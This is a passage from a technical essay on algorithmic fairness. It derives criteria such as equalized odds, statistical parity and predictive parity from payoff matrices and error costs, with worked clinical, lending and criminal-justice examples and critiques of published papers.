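Dropping the right-hand side does not bring back the simple equation in the gaps either. For A and B, equal expected error cost means

2·FNR_A + 0.5·FPR_A = 0.8·FNR_B + 0.8·FPR_B

This is still linear in the four rates, but the weights no longer match, so knowing the gaps is not enough. If both groups have an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 20%, their expected error costs are 0.30 and 0.24. If both have an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 40%, the costs are 0.40 and 0.40. Both gaps are zero in each case. In general, when two groups share the same error rates, their expected error costs differ by

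(π_A − π_B)·(c_FN·FNR − c_FP·FPR)

When groups have different base rates, equalized odds therefore gives them the same expected loss from errors only if ill people and healthy people lose the same amount to errors on average.

A planner can respond by counting only error costs, by weighting both groups by the same mix of true states, or by comparing ill people in one group with ill people in the other, and likewise for healthy people. These approaches lead to different constraints, and each requires an assumption that does not follow from the payoffs.

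### Counting only the cost of errors

The condition C_A = C_B leaves out the base-rate term. It assumes that a decision-maker is responsible for losses relative to perfect decisions, but not for illness being more common in one group. By this standard, the treatment recommendation is slightly unfair to A, by 0.06 per member.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, reject the premise for medicine. They criticize the usual net benefit formula, which measures gains relative to treating nobody and omits a term that is the same for every model. They point out that this term differs between subgroups. Under the usual formula, treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does the most harm where the disease is most common. They restore the term and compare groups by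 something close to total utility.

Their own results show how much this choice matters. Using records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, they modelled who should join a programme to prevent diabetes, and scored each ethnic group on a scale where 10,000 means no burden from the disease. With no programme, the white group scored 9,801 and the Asian group 9,380. A model that used ethnicity as a predictor raised the scores to 9,808 and 9,435. This narrowed the gap from 421 to 373, so almost nine tenths of the gap was more than better referrals could close. Sending a random 5% of patients to the programme also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only by harming both groups. A planner who looked only at the gap in total utility would have to count random referral as an improvement.

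Error cost avoids the flaw in net benefit because it measures losses relative to perfect decisions instead of gains over doing nothing. But the choice of baseline can reverse a comparison between groups. The original recommendation gains 1.70 per member for A and 0.56 for B over no treatment, so A appears to be favoured, yet its error cost is slightly higher for A than for B. The two measures rank decision rules in the same order for any single group, and disagree only in comparisons between groups.

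A more serious difficulty is that the base rate still weights the errors. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, consider a lender and assign a cost to applicants only when the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. Equalising the average cost per group member then requires

π_A·FNR_A = π_B·FNR_B

They call this a variant of equal opportunity, but it can differ greatly from equal opportunity. When a smaller share of a group is creditworthy, the lender may refuse a larger share of its creditworthy applicants. For example, if 50% of applicants in A and 20% in B are creditworthy, a lender who refuses 10% of the creditworthy applicants in A may refuse 25% of those in B.

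A false negative rate is also hard to measure in practice, because it requires knowing the true state of people who received D = 0. A bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Fadina and Schmidt avoid this problem by assuming that a refusal has the same payoff in both states (v01 = v00). Total expected utility then depends only on how many applicants the bank accepts and how many of those repay.

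Fadina and Schmidt illustrate the method with a mortgage worth 310,000 to a borrower who repays and 160,000 to one who defaults, while a refusal is worth 190,000. The bank accepts 80% of both groups, and 95% of accepted borrowers in the standard group repay, compared with 90% in the protected group. The average expected value is therefore 6,000 lower for the protected group. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that accepting only 60% of the protected group would remove the difference, but their calculation keeps the share of the group who are accepted and repay fixed at 72%, which is impossible if the bank accepts only 60%. If 90% of accepted borrowers still repay, acceptance has an expected value of 295,000, well above the value of a refusal, so the bank would have to accept more of the protected group, about 86%, to remove the difference.

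### Weighting both groups by a common mix

Another way to remove the influence of base rates is to calculate both groups' costs as if they had the same share m of ill members. The constraint is then

m·c_FN·ΔFNR + (1 − m)·c_FP·ΔFPR = 0

This restores the simple equation in the gaps in error rates between groups, which equalized odds always satisfies. It assumes that groups should be compared as though they had the same composition, even though the resulting figures no longer measure what their members actually lose.

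The difficulty is choosing m. The clinic that applied a threshold of 0.2 to everybody had a much higher FNR in B and a much higher FPR in A, but the average loss from its errors was 0.40 per member in both groups. With m = 0.5, the figures become 0.40 for A and 0.85 for B, so the clinic seems to treat B much worse. With m = 0.2, they are 0.54 and 0.40, so it seems to treat A worse. The comparison reverses when m is about 0.27, meaning that about 27% of the mix is ill.

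A natural candidate is the base rate of the two groups combined, which is 35% here, although it would change if one group grew. One half is another. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, use it in what they call the balanced cost-sensitive risk. They start from the error measure π·(1 − c)·FNR + (1 − π)·c·FPR, where c is a cost parameter between 0 and 1, then set π to one half and double the result:

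(1 − c)·FNR + c·FPR

They introduce this form to make fairness measures easier to analyse, not as a view about how to compare groups. They also show that it is the original measure with a different scale and cost parameter. The same is true of the constraint. A mix of 35% with costs of 4 to 1 gives the same line as a mix of 50% with costs of about 2.15 to 1. Anyone who picks a common mix is therefore also deciding the relative importance of the two errors, which the payoffs were meant to determine.

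### Conditioning on the true state

The remaining option is to compare groups separately for each true state. From the second line of the derivation, the expected utility of ill members is v11 − c_FN·FNR, and that of healthy members is v00 − c_FP·FPR. If both have to be equal across groups, and neither cost is zero, then

FNR_A = FNR_B and FPR_A = FPR_B

This is equalized odds, and it follows regardless of the base rates. Baumann and colleagues use the term "claim differentiator" for the feature that determines who should be compared with whom. Using Y as the claim differentiator assumes that people in the same true state have the same moral claim, and that a gain to a group's healthy members cannot make up for a loss to its ill members. Wilms and Heitz leave open whether to compare whole groups, people with the same Y, or people with the same D.

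Although the derivation began with payoffs, under this option the size of the loss from each error makes no difference, as long as there is some loss. A recommendation that satisfies the constraint for losses of 4 and 1 also satisfies it for losses of 1 and 100. The sizes matter only when equality is approximate. Baumann and colleagues show for equal opportunity that the gap in expected utility is the gap in rates multiplied by the loss. With losses of 4 units for a false negative and 1 for a false positive, a tolerance of 0.1 units for each true state would permit a gap of 2.5 percentage points in false negative rates and 10 in false positive rates.

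Applied to the original recommendation and to the clinic with a single threshold, the different comparisons give these results:

| | Recommendation: A | Recommendation: B | Clinic: A | Clinic: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected utility | −0.80 | −0.44 | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| Expected error cost | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Error cost with a common mix of 35% ill | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
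| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 64% | 10% |

The clinic is fair if only error costs count. The recommendation is fair with a common mix or after conditioning on the true state. Neither is fair in total utility. All of these verdicts are based on the same payoff matrix, so people who prefer different fairness criteria would still disagree even if they agreed on the payoffs.

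### Equality for every pair of costs

The payoffs may themselves be in dispute. Patients differ in how much they mind a useless treatment, and a planner might want an equality that holds whatever the costs are. Let x be the difference between A and B in the share of members who are missed cases, and y the difference in the share who are false alarms. Expected error costs are equal if

c_FN·x + c_FP·y = 0

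For costs of 4 and 1 this is 4x + y = 0, and for costs of 1 and 1 it is x + y = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3x = 0, so x and y are both zero. Any two cost pairs with different ratios give the same result, so even a modest disagreement about the costs rules out all offsetting between the two kinds of error.

If the base rates are equal, x = π·ΔFNR and y = (1 − π)·ΔFPR, so both error-rate gaps must be zero. This gives an argument for equalized odds that does not rely on treating Y as a claim differentiator. Even someone who allows the gaps to offset each other must accept equalized odds if they want equality under more than one view of the costs.

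The argument leads elsewhere if the base rates differ. What must be equal then is the joint probability of each error, the share of all members who are both ill and untreated and the share who are both healthy and treated:

π_A·FNR_A = π_B·FNR_B and (1 − π_A)·FPR_A = (1 − π_B)·FPR_B

To match the original recommendation's results in group A, group B would need 50 missed cases and 100 false alarms per 1,000 members, which means an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 12.5%. An ill member of B would then be two and a half times as likely to go untreated as an ill member of A. Only error-free decisions can satisfy both this condition and equalized odds, because multiplying equal error rates by unequal base rates gives equal results only when the error rates are zero. When base rates are unequal, disagreement about how bad each kind of error is supports equalized odds only if one already accepts a common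 mix or a separate comparison for each true state.

The corresponding requirement for total utility is stricter still. Fadina and Schmidt show that if two groups have the same probability for each of the four cells, their expected utilities are equal for any payoff matrix. They also prove that equal base rates and equalized odds guarantee equal utility if a false positive and a false negative have the same payoff. Their first result makes that condition unnecessary, since the base rate and the two error rates determine all four cells. Conversely, if the groups' probabilities differ for any cell, their expected utilities differ under a payoff matrix in which only that cell has a nonzero payoff. When base rates differ, no decision rule can equalise total utility for every payoff matrix, since the probabilities of the two cells for ill people always add up to the group's base rate, π.

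## Which fairness criteria the derivation recovers

Comparing ill people with ill people, and healthy people with healthy people, turned equal expected utility into equalized odds. Other comparisons and other payoffs lead to most of the other standard criteria. Baumann and colleagues show this by breaking a fairness criterion down into four choices: the payoff matrix of the decision subjects, the groups, the claim differentiator J, and the pattern of justice, meaning the kind of distribution that counts as fair. The standard criteria all use equality as the pattern, although there are others, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible. The general condition is then

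E[V | J = j, A = a] = E[V | J = j, A = b]

for every value j that matters morally, where E[V | …] is the average payoff of the people who fit the description after the bar. The payoff matrix has to be the same for both groups. The criteria therefore differ in what should be equal and for whom, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out.

### Statistical parity

Suppose that people care only about the decision and not about their true state. Then v11 and v10 have a common value v1, and v01 and v00 have a common value v0. A member of group a gets v1 with probability P(D = 1 | A = a) and v0 otherwise, so the group's average payoff is

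E[V | A = a] = v0 + (v1 − v0)·P(D = 1 | A = a)

Without a claim differentiator, this average has to be the same for groups a and b. Subtracting v0 from both sides and dividing by v1 − v0 leaves

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

which is statistical parity. The division requires v1 and v0 to differ. If they don't, nobody cares about the decision and every decision rule is fair.

In terms of error costs, c_FN is v1 − v0 and c_FP is v0 − v1, so a false positive benefits one person exactly as much as a false negative harms another. If v1 is larger than v0, everyone prefers D = 1, however unlikely they are to have Y = 1. A cash grant comes close to this case, because the money is worth about as much to ineligible recipients as to eligible ones. The treatment example differs because healthy patients are better off without the treatment.

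The condition on payoffs is slightly stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a loan is worth the same to everybody, but people who can repay are better off by h whether or not they get one. This adds π·h to each group's average utility. If base rates are equal, both averages rise by the same amount and statistical parity still follows. If base rates differ, equal total utility requires the lender to accept a larger share of the group with fewer creditworthy members, to make up for that group's lower starting average.

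### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Now let Y be the claim differentiator. As before, the average payoff is v11 − c_FN·FNR for people with Y = 1 and v00 − c_FP·FPR for people with Y = 0. Requiring both averages to be equal across groups gives equalized odds. If only people with Y = 1 count, only the first average has to be equal across groups. As long as c_FN is not zero, this holds exactly when the groups have equal false negative rates, which is equal opportunity.

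According to Baumann and colleagues, a lender who applies equal opportunity to men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to every applicant, and that only the claims of applicants who would repay count. They think both assumptions are open to dispute, because a loan also has consequences for people who default on it.

The decision to leave some people out is clearer in an earlier version of the framework, in Baumann and Heitz's *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022), which they apply to judges who detain or release defendants. The benefit is release, and the "justifier", their name for the claim differentiator, is whether the defendant would reoffend. This would give equalized odds, but they hold that only the detention of people who are no danger matters for fairness, and that differences in how many future reoffenders go free are morally irrelevant. The criterion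 therefore reduces to equal false positive rates. A model they trained on ProPublica's data, with a single threshold of 0.5, doesn't meet it, with false positive rates of 35% for Black defendants and 21% for white ones. They add that leaving people out in the same way would be wrong for loans if borrowers are harmed by loans they cannot repay, because fairness might then require an equal distribution of that harm.

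### Predictive parity

Predictive parity follows from using the decision itself as the claim differentiator. People with D = 1 get v11 if Y = 1 and v10 if Y = 0, so

E[V | D = 1, A = a] = v10 + (v11 − v10)·P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a)

If v11 and v10 differ, these averages are equal exactly when the positive predictive values are equal. For people with D = 0, the average depends in the same way on the false omission rate, P(Y = 1 | D = 0), which is the share of them with Y = 1.

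The algebra hardly changes, but the payoff difference v11 − v10 compares two true states under the same decision, whereas the error costs c_FN and c_FP compare two decisions for a person whose true state is fixed. In the treatment example, v11 − v10 is zero because every treated patient has a payoff of −1, whether ill or healthy. The payoffs therefore provide no reason to equalise the predictive values, which are 82% in group A and 53% in group B.

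That changes if the illness also does the 3 units of untreatable damage considered earlier, which affect neither the error costs nor the best decision for any patient. The average payoff of treated patients becomes −3.45 in A and −2.59 in B, and making these equal would require predictive parity. The case for predictive parity can therefore depend entirely on harm that the decision-maker cannot prevent, which makes it a strange criterion for judging how a clinic distributes error costs.

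### The whole mapping

The table lists all the fairness criteria from Baumann and colleagues. Conditional statistical parity uses a set of legitimate attributes L, such as exam results, as the claim differentiator. Sufficiency combines predictive parity with equal false omission rates.

| Criterion | Whose average payoff must be equal | Condition on payoffs | Moral assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All members | v11 = v10 ≠ v01 = v00 | Everyone has the same claim, and the decision is worth the same to people in either true state |
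| Conditional statistical parity | Members with the same L | v11 = v10 ≠ v01 = v00 | Only differences in L justify different prospects |
| Equal opportunity | Members with Y = 1 | v11 ≠ v01 | People with Y = 1 have equal claims, and the rest have none that counts |
| False positive rate parity | Members with Y = 0 | v10 ≠ v00 | People with Y = 0 have equal claims, and the rest have none that counts |
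| Equalized odds | Members with Y = 1, and separately those with Y = 0 | v11 ≠ v01 and v10 ≠ v00 | The true state determines a person's claim |
| Predictive parity | Members with D = 1 | v11 ≠ v10 | People who receive D = 1 have equal claims, and the rest have none that counts |
| False omission rate parity | Members with D = 0 | v01 ≠ v00 | People who receive D = 0 have equal claims, and the rest have none that counts |
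| Sufficiency | Members with D = 1, and separately those with D = 0 | v11 ≠ v10 and v01 ≠ v00 | The decision determines a person's claim |

Accuracy parity, which requires an equal share of correct decisions in each group, also fits the scheme. If a correct decision is worth 1 to everybody and an error is worth 0, a group's average payoff is

1 − π·FNR − (1 − π)·FPR

which is its share of correct decisions. The assumption is that everyone has the same claim and that both errors cost the person equally.

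Most payoff matrices do not lead to a named criterion. The original treatment example, with costs of 4 and 1 and no claim differentiator, gives a linear constraint that is neither statistical parity nor accuracy parity. Baumann and Heitz allowed only two kinds of benefit, one equal to the decision and the other to the true state. Baumann and colleagues consider it an improvement that they can use any payoff matrix, because people can then compare the consequences of decisions instead of the decisions themselves.

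A criterion also does not measure outcomes for people it leaves out of the comparison. Fadina and Schmidt point out that equal predictive values do not guarantee equal expected utility for whole groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 500 ill members. A clinic treats 100 people in one group, 90 of them ill, and 400 people in the other, 360 of them ill. The predictive value is 90% in both groups, but 410 ill people go untreated in the first and 140 in the second.

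### Why predictive parity is not a linear constraint

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, classify statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity as linear criteria. They classify predictive parity and false omission rate parity as linear-fractional, because these compare ratios of weighted sums of each group's error rates.

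The positive predictive value of a group is

π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)·FPR]

The denominator is the share of the group that receives D = 1, because averaging over a subgroup means dividing by its size. The share with Y = 1 is π, which is fixed before anyone makes a decision, but the share with D = 1 depends on the decision rule. The error rates therefore appear in the denominator as well as the numerator, which leads to products of the two groups' error rates that no fixed set of weights can express.

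This matters when a decision-maker combines decision rules. If two rules satisfy the same linear constraint, so does a rule that flips a coin for each person to choose between them, because its error rates are the averages of theirs. Predictive parity lacks this property. The clinic's rule, for example, has a predictive value of 90% in both groups. A more lenient rule treats 400 people in the first group, 240 of them ill, and 100 in the second, 60 of them ill, so its predictive value is 60% in both. If the clinic flips a coin for each patient to choose between these rules, it treats 250 people in each group on average. About 165 of those in the first group are ill, compared with 210 in the second, so the predictive values are 66% and 84%, a gap of 18 percentage points.

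The difficulty disappears if the common value is known in advance. Requiring the predictive value to be q in a given group means

(1 − q)·π(1 − FNR) = q·(1 − π)·FPR

which is linear, because q is now a fixed number. With q = 0.8, for example, each group must have four true positives for every false positive. This is also why the condition for following a recommendation to treat was linear, even though it was equivalent to a predictive value above p*. The threshold p* came from the payoffs and did not depend on the other group.

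Jiang and Dobriban use this to find good decision rules under a tolerance δ. They require each group's predictive value to be within δ/2 of a common value q, which gives two linear inequalities per group. They then solve a linear program for each q on a grid and keep the best result. Predictive parity is therefore still manageable in practice, but it requires searching over linear programs rather than solving just one.

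### A judge whose only harmful error is wrongful detention

With the mapping, one can start from a description of harm and derive the criterion that follows. Loi and Heitz (2022) do this in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* for a judge who decides whether people stay in prison. Let D = 1 mean that the person is detained, and Y = 1 that the person would reoffend if released. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, the detention of someone who would not reoffend, so v10 = −1 and all other payoffs are zero. Therefore c_FP = 1 and c_FN = 0.

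The average harm to people who would not reoffend is then the false positive rate, and the average harm to people who would reoffend is zero. If men and women have equal error rates, neither sex is worse off among people with the same true state. Only the false positive rates have to be equal for this, since a false negative does not harm the defendant.

Loi and Heitz use the example to argue that predictions can have a different meaning for two groups without being unfair. Suppose that half of 1,000 men and a fifth of 1,000 women would reoffend, and that the false positive rate is 20% and the false negative rate 10% for both groups. Then 82% of the detained men would have reoffended but only 53% of the detained women, which violates predictive parity. Loi and Heitz adopt the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. Under this definition, a practice that involves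 no hostility toward a group or belief in its inferiority discriminates against that group only if it makes the group worse off relative to others. A woman who would not reoffend has the same 20% chance of wrongful detention as a man who would not, so they conclude that the judge does not discriminate.

This conclusion depends on using Y as the claim differentiator. Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a footnote that the average harm per defendant, (1 − π)·FPR, differs between the groups. It is 0.10 for the men and 0.16 for the women, because the judge could wrongly detain a larger share of the women. Lowering the women's average to 0.10 would require a false positive rate of 12.5% for them. In an appendix, Loi and Heitz prove that equalising average harm does not require equal predictive values either. Their argument against a general requirement of calibration therefore still holds under this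 alternative, but their argument for equal error rates fails.

The payoffs are also debatable, since they imply that detention does not harm a future reoffender. Loi and Heitz call this a reasonable and simple model, and say that other models might lead to other requirements. If detention lowers every defendant's utility by 1 unit, comparing whole groups gives statistical parity, and comparing people with the same Y gives equalized odds. Baumann and Heitz count detention as a loss for everybody, and reach false positive rate parity by denying that future reoffenders have a claim to release. Both papers support the same constraint, but an objection to one need not affect the other. Someone who thinks detention harms even future reoffenders would reject Loi and Heitz's payoffs, but might still agree with Baumann and Heitz that this harm is deserved.

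### An earlier mapping to equality of opportunity

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues had already derived several of these criteria from theories of equality of opportunity. These theories hold that people's prospects may depend on what they are morally accountable for, but not on circumstances such as sex or family background. Heidari and colleagues give each person an actual utility, which is what the person gets, and an "effort-based" utility, which is what the person should get given what they are accountable for. The person's advantage is the actual utility minus the effort-based utility.

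The version named after the philosopher John Rawls requires that people with the same effort-based utility face the same distribution of advantage, whatever their circumstances. Let D be the actual utility and Y the effort-based utility, so advantage is D − Y. Among people with Y = 1, advantage is −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise, so its distribution is the same across groups exactly when the false negative rates are equal. Among people with Y = 0, advantage is 1 for a false positive and 0 otherwise, so the false positive rates must also be equal. Together, these two conditions are equalized odds. If everyone instead has the same effort-based utility, the requirement becomes statistical parity.

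Heidari and colleagues warn that the case for equalized odds depends on the assumption that people with the same true state Y deserve the same. Y may reflect past injustice. They also criticise accuracy parity for treating an employee who earns more than they deserve the same as one who earns less than they deserve.

In one example from Heidari and colleagues, the payoffs do not match the criterion they are meant to illustrate. The example illustrates statistical parity with an invasive medical examination. Patients who have the suspected disease receive a payoff of 1 if they are examined and −1 if they are not, and the payoffs are reversed for patients without the disease. Everyone has the same claim. Because these payoffs reward correct decisions rather than examinations, equal average payoffs across groups require accuracy parity. Heidari and colleagues then ask for equal chances of being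 examined among patients with the disease and among patients without it, which is equalized odds.

They derive predictive parity from luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off through bad luck. The economist John Roemer's version measures effort by a person's rank within their own group. Suppose years of education count as effort, and Alice has 5 years, Anna 3, Ben 7 and Bob 5. The Rawlsian version gives Alice the same job prospects as Bob, who has the same education. Roemer's version gives her the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks highest within their own sex.

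Heidari and colleagues then reverse the two utilities, so that people are accountable for the prediction and benefit from the true state. Their most convincing example is an online course with a difficult oral exam. Students who fail have to wait a year before trying again, so software predicts from their study habits whether they would pass. Students benefit from passing rather than from the prediction itself, and they are responsible for how they have studied. Fairness then requires that students predicted to pass are equally likely to do so, whatever their race. Heidari and colleagues argue that, for a similar reason, the law punishes equally dangerous drunk drivers equally, whether or not they cause an accident.

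The proof treats the two possible predictions as the only two ranks, which works properly only if both groups have the same share of positive predictions. In the treatment example, 55% of A and 34% of B receive D = 1. If each group is ordered from untreated to treated, the person at the 60th percentile is treated in A but not in B. A strict comparison by rank would have to compare these two people, but predictive parity does not. The simpler derivation with D as the claim differentiator avoids this problem, but gives no reason why the decision should determine anyone's claim.

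The mapping also offers a moral interpretation of the proofs that equalized odds and predictive parity conflict when base rates differ. Heidari and colleagues argue that the two criteria rest on incompatible views of what people are accountable for, and that usually at most one of these views is acceptable in a given case. If so, being unable to satisfy both criteria is no great loss. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe would then have to explain why defendants are accountable for their risk label rather than for what they go on to do. Its actual defence concerned what a judge can learn from the label, not what defendants deserve.

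To show that the choice has practical consequences, Heidari and colleagues trained models to predict crime rates in 1,994 American communities. Equalising the average errors for white-majority and other communities removed the gaps quickly, but left the disadvantaged group with much lower average utility than it had under a model trained to raise the utility of the worst-off group. They made up the utility functions for illustration, so the size of this effect means little.

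### Two sets of payoffs and counterfactual outcomes

All these derivations require someone to choose the claim differentiator on moral grounds. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, instead derive it from the decision subject's benefit and the decision-maker's cost. A person is qualified if some available decision rule would produce a good outcome for both, meaning a benefit of at least τ and a cost of at most ρ. Their version of equal opportunity requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance of a good outcome for themselves. In a simple model of lending, every applicant wants a loan and the lender wants to make correct decisions. Only a loan to someone who will repay satisfies both, so the qualified applicants are those with Y = 1, and the criterion reduces to ordinary equal opportunity.

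Blandin and Kash also define a version that compares average benefits, but they mostly use the one with a threshold because a few extreme outcomes can dominate an average. However, a threshold discards the size of the payoffs. In an experiment with the German credit data, they assume that applicants have the same costs as the lender, 5 for a default and 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and they count only a default as a bad outcome. When whole groups are compared, fairness then requires (1 − π)·FPR to be equal across them, even if a default cost 500. The measure therefore gives refusals no weight, although Blandin and Kash say that it gives defaults more weight than refusals.

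Their more important change is to ask what would have happened under a different decision. The derivation treats Y as fixed, but prison may affect whether someone reoffends. Blandin and Kash adapt an example by Imai and Jiang in which 1,000 inmates fall into four types:

| | Minority, detained | Minority, released | Majority, detained | Majority, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: will not reoffend either way | 40 | 160 | 40 | 160 |
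| Backlash: reoffends only if detained | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Preventable: reoffends only if released | 80 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Dangerous: reoffends either way | 120 | 30 | 80 | 20 |

Suppose that an auditor sets Y = 1 for everyone who in fact reoffends. In each group, 300 inmates do not: the 200 safe ones, the 20 backlash inmates whom the judge released, and the 80 preventable ones whom the judge detained. The judge detained 120 of these 300, so the false positive rate is 40% in both groups and the decisions look fair. (Blandin and Kash code release as the positive decision, so they call this equal opportunity.)

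The inmates who could have had a good outcome for both sides are the safe and backlash types, who would not reoffend if released. The judge detained 80 of the 260 such inmates in the minority (31%) and 60 of the 240 in the majority (25%). The auditor missed this gap because detention caused 40 backlash inmates in the minority and 20 in the majority to reoffend, which removed them from the count of people wrongly detained. The auditor also counted preventable inmates as wrongly detained, even though detaining them had prevented a crime.

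The remedy is to define Y as what a person would do if released, as Loi and Heitz do in the judge example, rather than what the person is later seen to do. The resulting constraint is still linear, but its error rates are harder to measure. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so an auditor cannot tell safe detainees from preventable ones. Blandin and Kash suggest estimating the missing outcomes with causal inference, but any verdict about fairness then depends on the assumptions behind those estimates.

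## What the derivation assumes about the cost of an error

So far we have treated c_FN and c_FP as fixed numbers, which assumes that all false negatives have the same cost and that all false positives do too. This is rarely true. For example, a missed illness may clear up on its own or be fatal.

### Errors of the same kind can differ in cost

If costs vary between people, false negatives cost a group

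π·FNR·(average c_FN among the missed cases)

per member. The derivation puts the average over all ill members in the bracket. The two averages agree if a patient's severity has no influence on whether the recommendation misses them, but otherwise they can be far apart. Suppose that half of the 500 ill members of group A have a mild case, where going untreated costs 1, and half have a severe case, where it costs 7. The average is still 4. If all of the 50 missed cases are mild, the group loses 0.05 per member, and if all are severe it loses 0.35. The false negative rate is 10% either way.

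Splitting the true state more finely fixes this. With separate false negative rates for mild and severe cases, the loss is 0.25·1·FNR_mild + 0.25·7·FNR_severe, which is linear again but requires data on severity. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021) suggest a similar version of equal opportunity for lending, which weights each creditworthy applicant by the amount they want to borrow, so that refusing a small loan counts for less than refusing a mortgage.

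Even the sign of the cost can vary between borrowers. In *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024), the payoff of 160,000 for a mortgage that ends in default is an average. The borrower ends up with 210,000 if the forced sale of the house goes well and 110,000 if it goes badly. A refusal is worth 190,000, so a false positive leaves some borrowers 20,000 better off than a refusal would have and others 80,000 worse off. If three quarters of one group's sales go badly but only a quarter of another's, the average cost of a false positive is 55,000 in the first group and 5,000 in the second, a difference that equal false positive rates would hide.

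### People who use a score for themselves

Loi and Heitz use an example about films to raise a related problem. Watching a film you like is worth 1, watching one you dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If p is the probability that you will like the film, watching has an expected value of 2p − 1, so you should watch when p is above 0.5. Ann and Bob each get a score from a recommendation service and treat it as p. Only Ann's scores are accurate.

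If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann's average payoff is 0.25 per film. Suppose Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, capped at 1. He then also watches the films with p between 0.3 and 0.5, and his average falls to 0.21. If the service treats all men like Bob and all women like Ann, it leaves men worse off, which Loi and Heitz count as discrimination.

Loi and Heitz argue that comparing error rates can fail to detect such harm. Suppose the service misleads men and women into watching equally many films that they should have skipped, and never puts them off a film that they should have watched. The men's mistakes are films with p near 0.1 and an expected payoff of about −0.8, while the women's are films with p near 0.4 and an expected payoff of about −0.2. If each group makes 100 such mistakes, the men can expect to lose about 80 units and the women about 20.

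Loi and Heitz use "false positive" in a different sense, so their example is not a counterexample to the derivation. They count every decision to watch a film with p below 0.5, even if the viewer turns out to like it. Under the definition used here, a false positive is a film that someone watches and dislikes, so the men have about 90 and the women about 60. With the same payoffs and base rates for both sexes, equal FPR and FNR in this sense would guarantee equal expected utility. The example does show that counting bad choices is not enough, because watching a film with p below 0.5 lowers expected utility by 1 − 2p, which grows as p falls.

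A better reason to care about calibration here is that people who use a score for themselves have different alternatives. Suppose the service shows 0.8 for a film with a true p of 0.6. Someone whose alternative is worth 0 isn't harmed, since they should watch it anyway. But someone with a good book, worth 0.5 to them, should watch only if p is above 0.75. If they rely on the score, they give up 0.5 for an expected payoff of 0.2. Loi and Heitz note in a footnote that when many users have different alternatives, an uncalibrated score is very likely to mislead some of them.

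Swap regret is how much someone could have gained by consistently replacing one of their choices with another, such as skipping every film they chose to watch. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), predictions are calibrated if and only if nobody who takes them at face value has any swap regret, whatever their options and payoffs. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) credits Foster and Vohra with showing in 1997 that people who respond optimally to calibrated forecasts have vanishing swap regret over time.

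Equal error rates offer no such protection. They apply to one threshold, but each user of a score has their own. A score can also satisfy them while misleading both groups equally badly. The same is true of the version of calibration that Loi and Heitz discuss, which only requires a given score to mean the same for both groups. A score protects the user if it matches the actual frequency within their own group. Even then, the groups may not be equally well off, because a service with no information about men's tastes could give men a calibrated score of 0.5 for every film, which would be useless to them.

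### Costs can differ between groups

The derivation also gives both groups the same payoff matrix, as do Baumann and colleagues throughout their mapping from payoffs to fairness criteria. They note that one could drop this assumption and cite the economist Amartya Sen's argument that the same resources do not give everyone the same options in life. Gupta and colleagues use a single utility function for all decision subjects, while Wilms and Heitz let it vary between groups but not within them.

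With group-specific costs, equal expected error cost becomes

π_A·c_FN,A·FNR_A + (1 − π_A)·c_FP,A·FPR_A = π_B·c_FN,B·FNR_B + (1 − π_B)·c_FP,B·FPR_B

This is still linear in the error rates, but equal error rates no longer satisfy it even if the base rates are equal. In that case the groups' losses differ by

π·(c_FN,A − c_FN,B)·FNR + (1 − π)·(c_FP,A − c_FP,B)·FPR

Suppose that half of all office workers and half of all day labourers are ill. An office worker loses 4 units from a missed case, and a day labourer, who has no sick pay, loses 8. Either loses 1 unit from a false alarm. If both groups have an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 20%, office workers lose 0.30 units on average and day labourers lose 0.50. To lower the labourers' average loss to 0.30 without changing their FPR, their FNR would have to be 5%.

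The problem remains when we compare only people in the same true state. Ill office workers lose 0.4 each on average, and ill day labourers lose 0.8. Equalizing these losses requires c_FN,A·FNR_A = c_FN,B·FNR_B, so a group harmed twice as much by a missed case must have half the false negative rate. Equalized odds follows from the payoffs only if each type of error does the same harm in both groups.

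*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) concludes that if a lender's false negatives harm one group more than another, the lender should make fewer of them in that group. It adds that this would indirectly favour historically disadvantaged groups, because their members often have lower incomes.

Different costs also undermine the case for a single threshold. The formula for p* gives 0.2 for office workers and about 0.11 for day labourers. A doctor who wants only to maximise the patients' total utility should therefore treat a labourer with a 15% chance of being ill but not an office worker with the same chance.

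Such adjustments would be more accurate if they used each patient's own circumstances rather than a group average, since some office workers have no sick pay either. The two groups' costs must also be in the same unit, and a survey may not show whether two patients mean the same thing by "very bad". It also matters who bears the cost. *OmniFair* (2021), a system for training models under fairness constraints that the user specifies, includes a constraint on the average cost of errors, with the same costs for a false positive and a false negative in every group. In its example about reoffending, a false negative harms the community, so making that cost equal for Black and white defendants does not make the defendants themselves equally well off.

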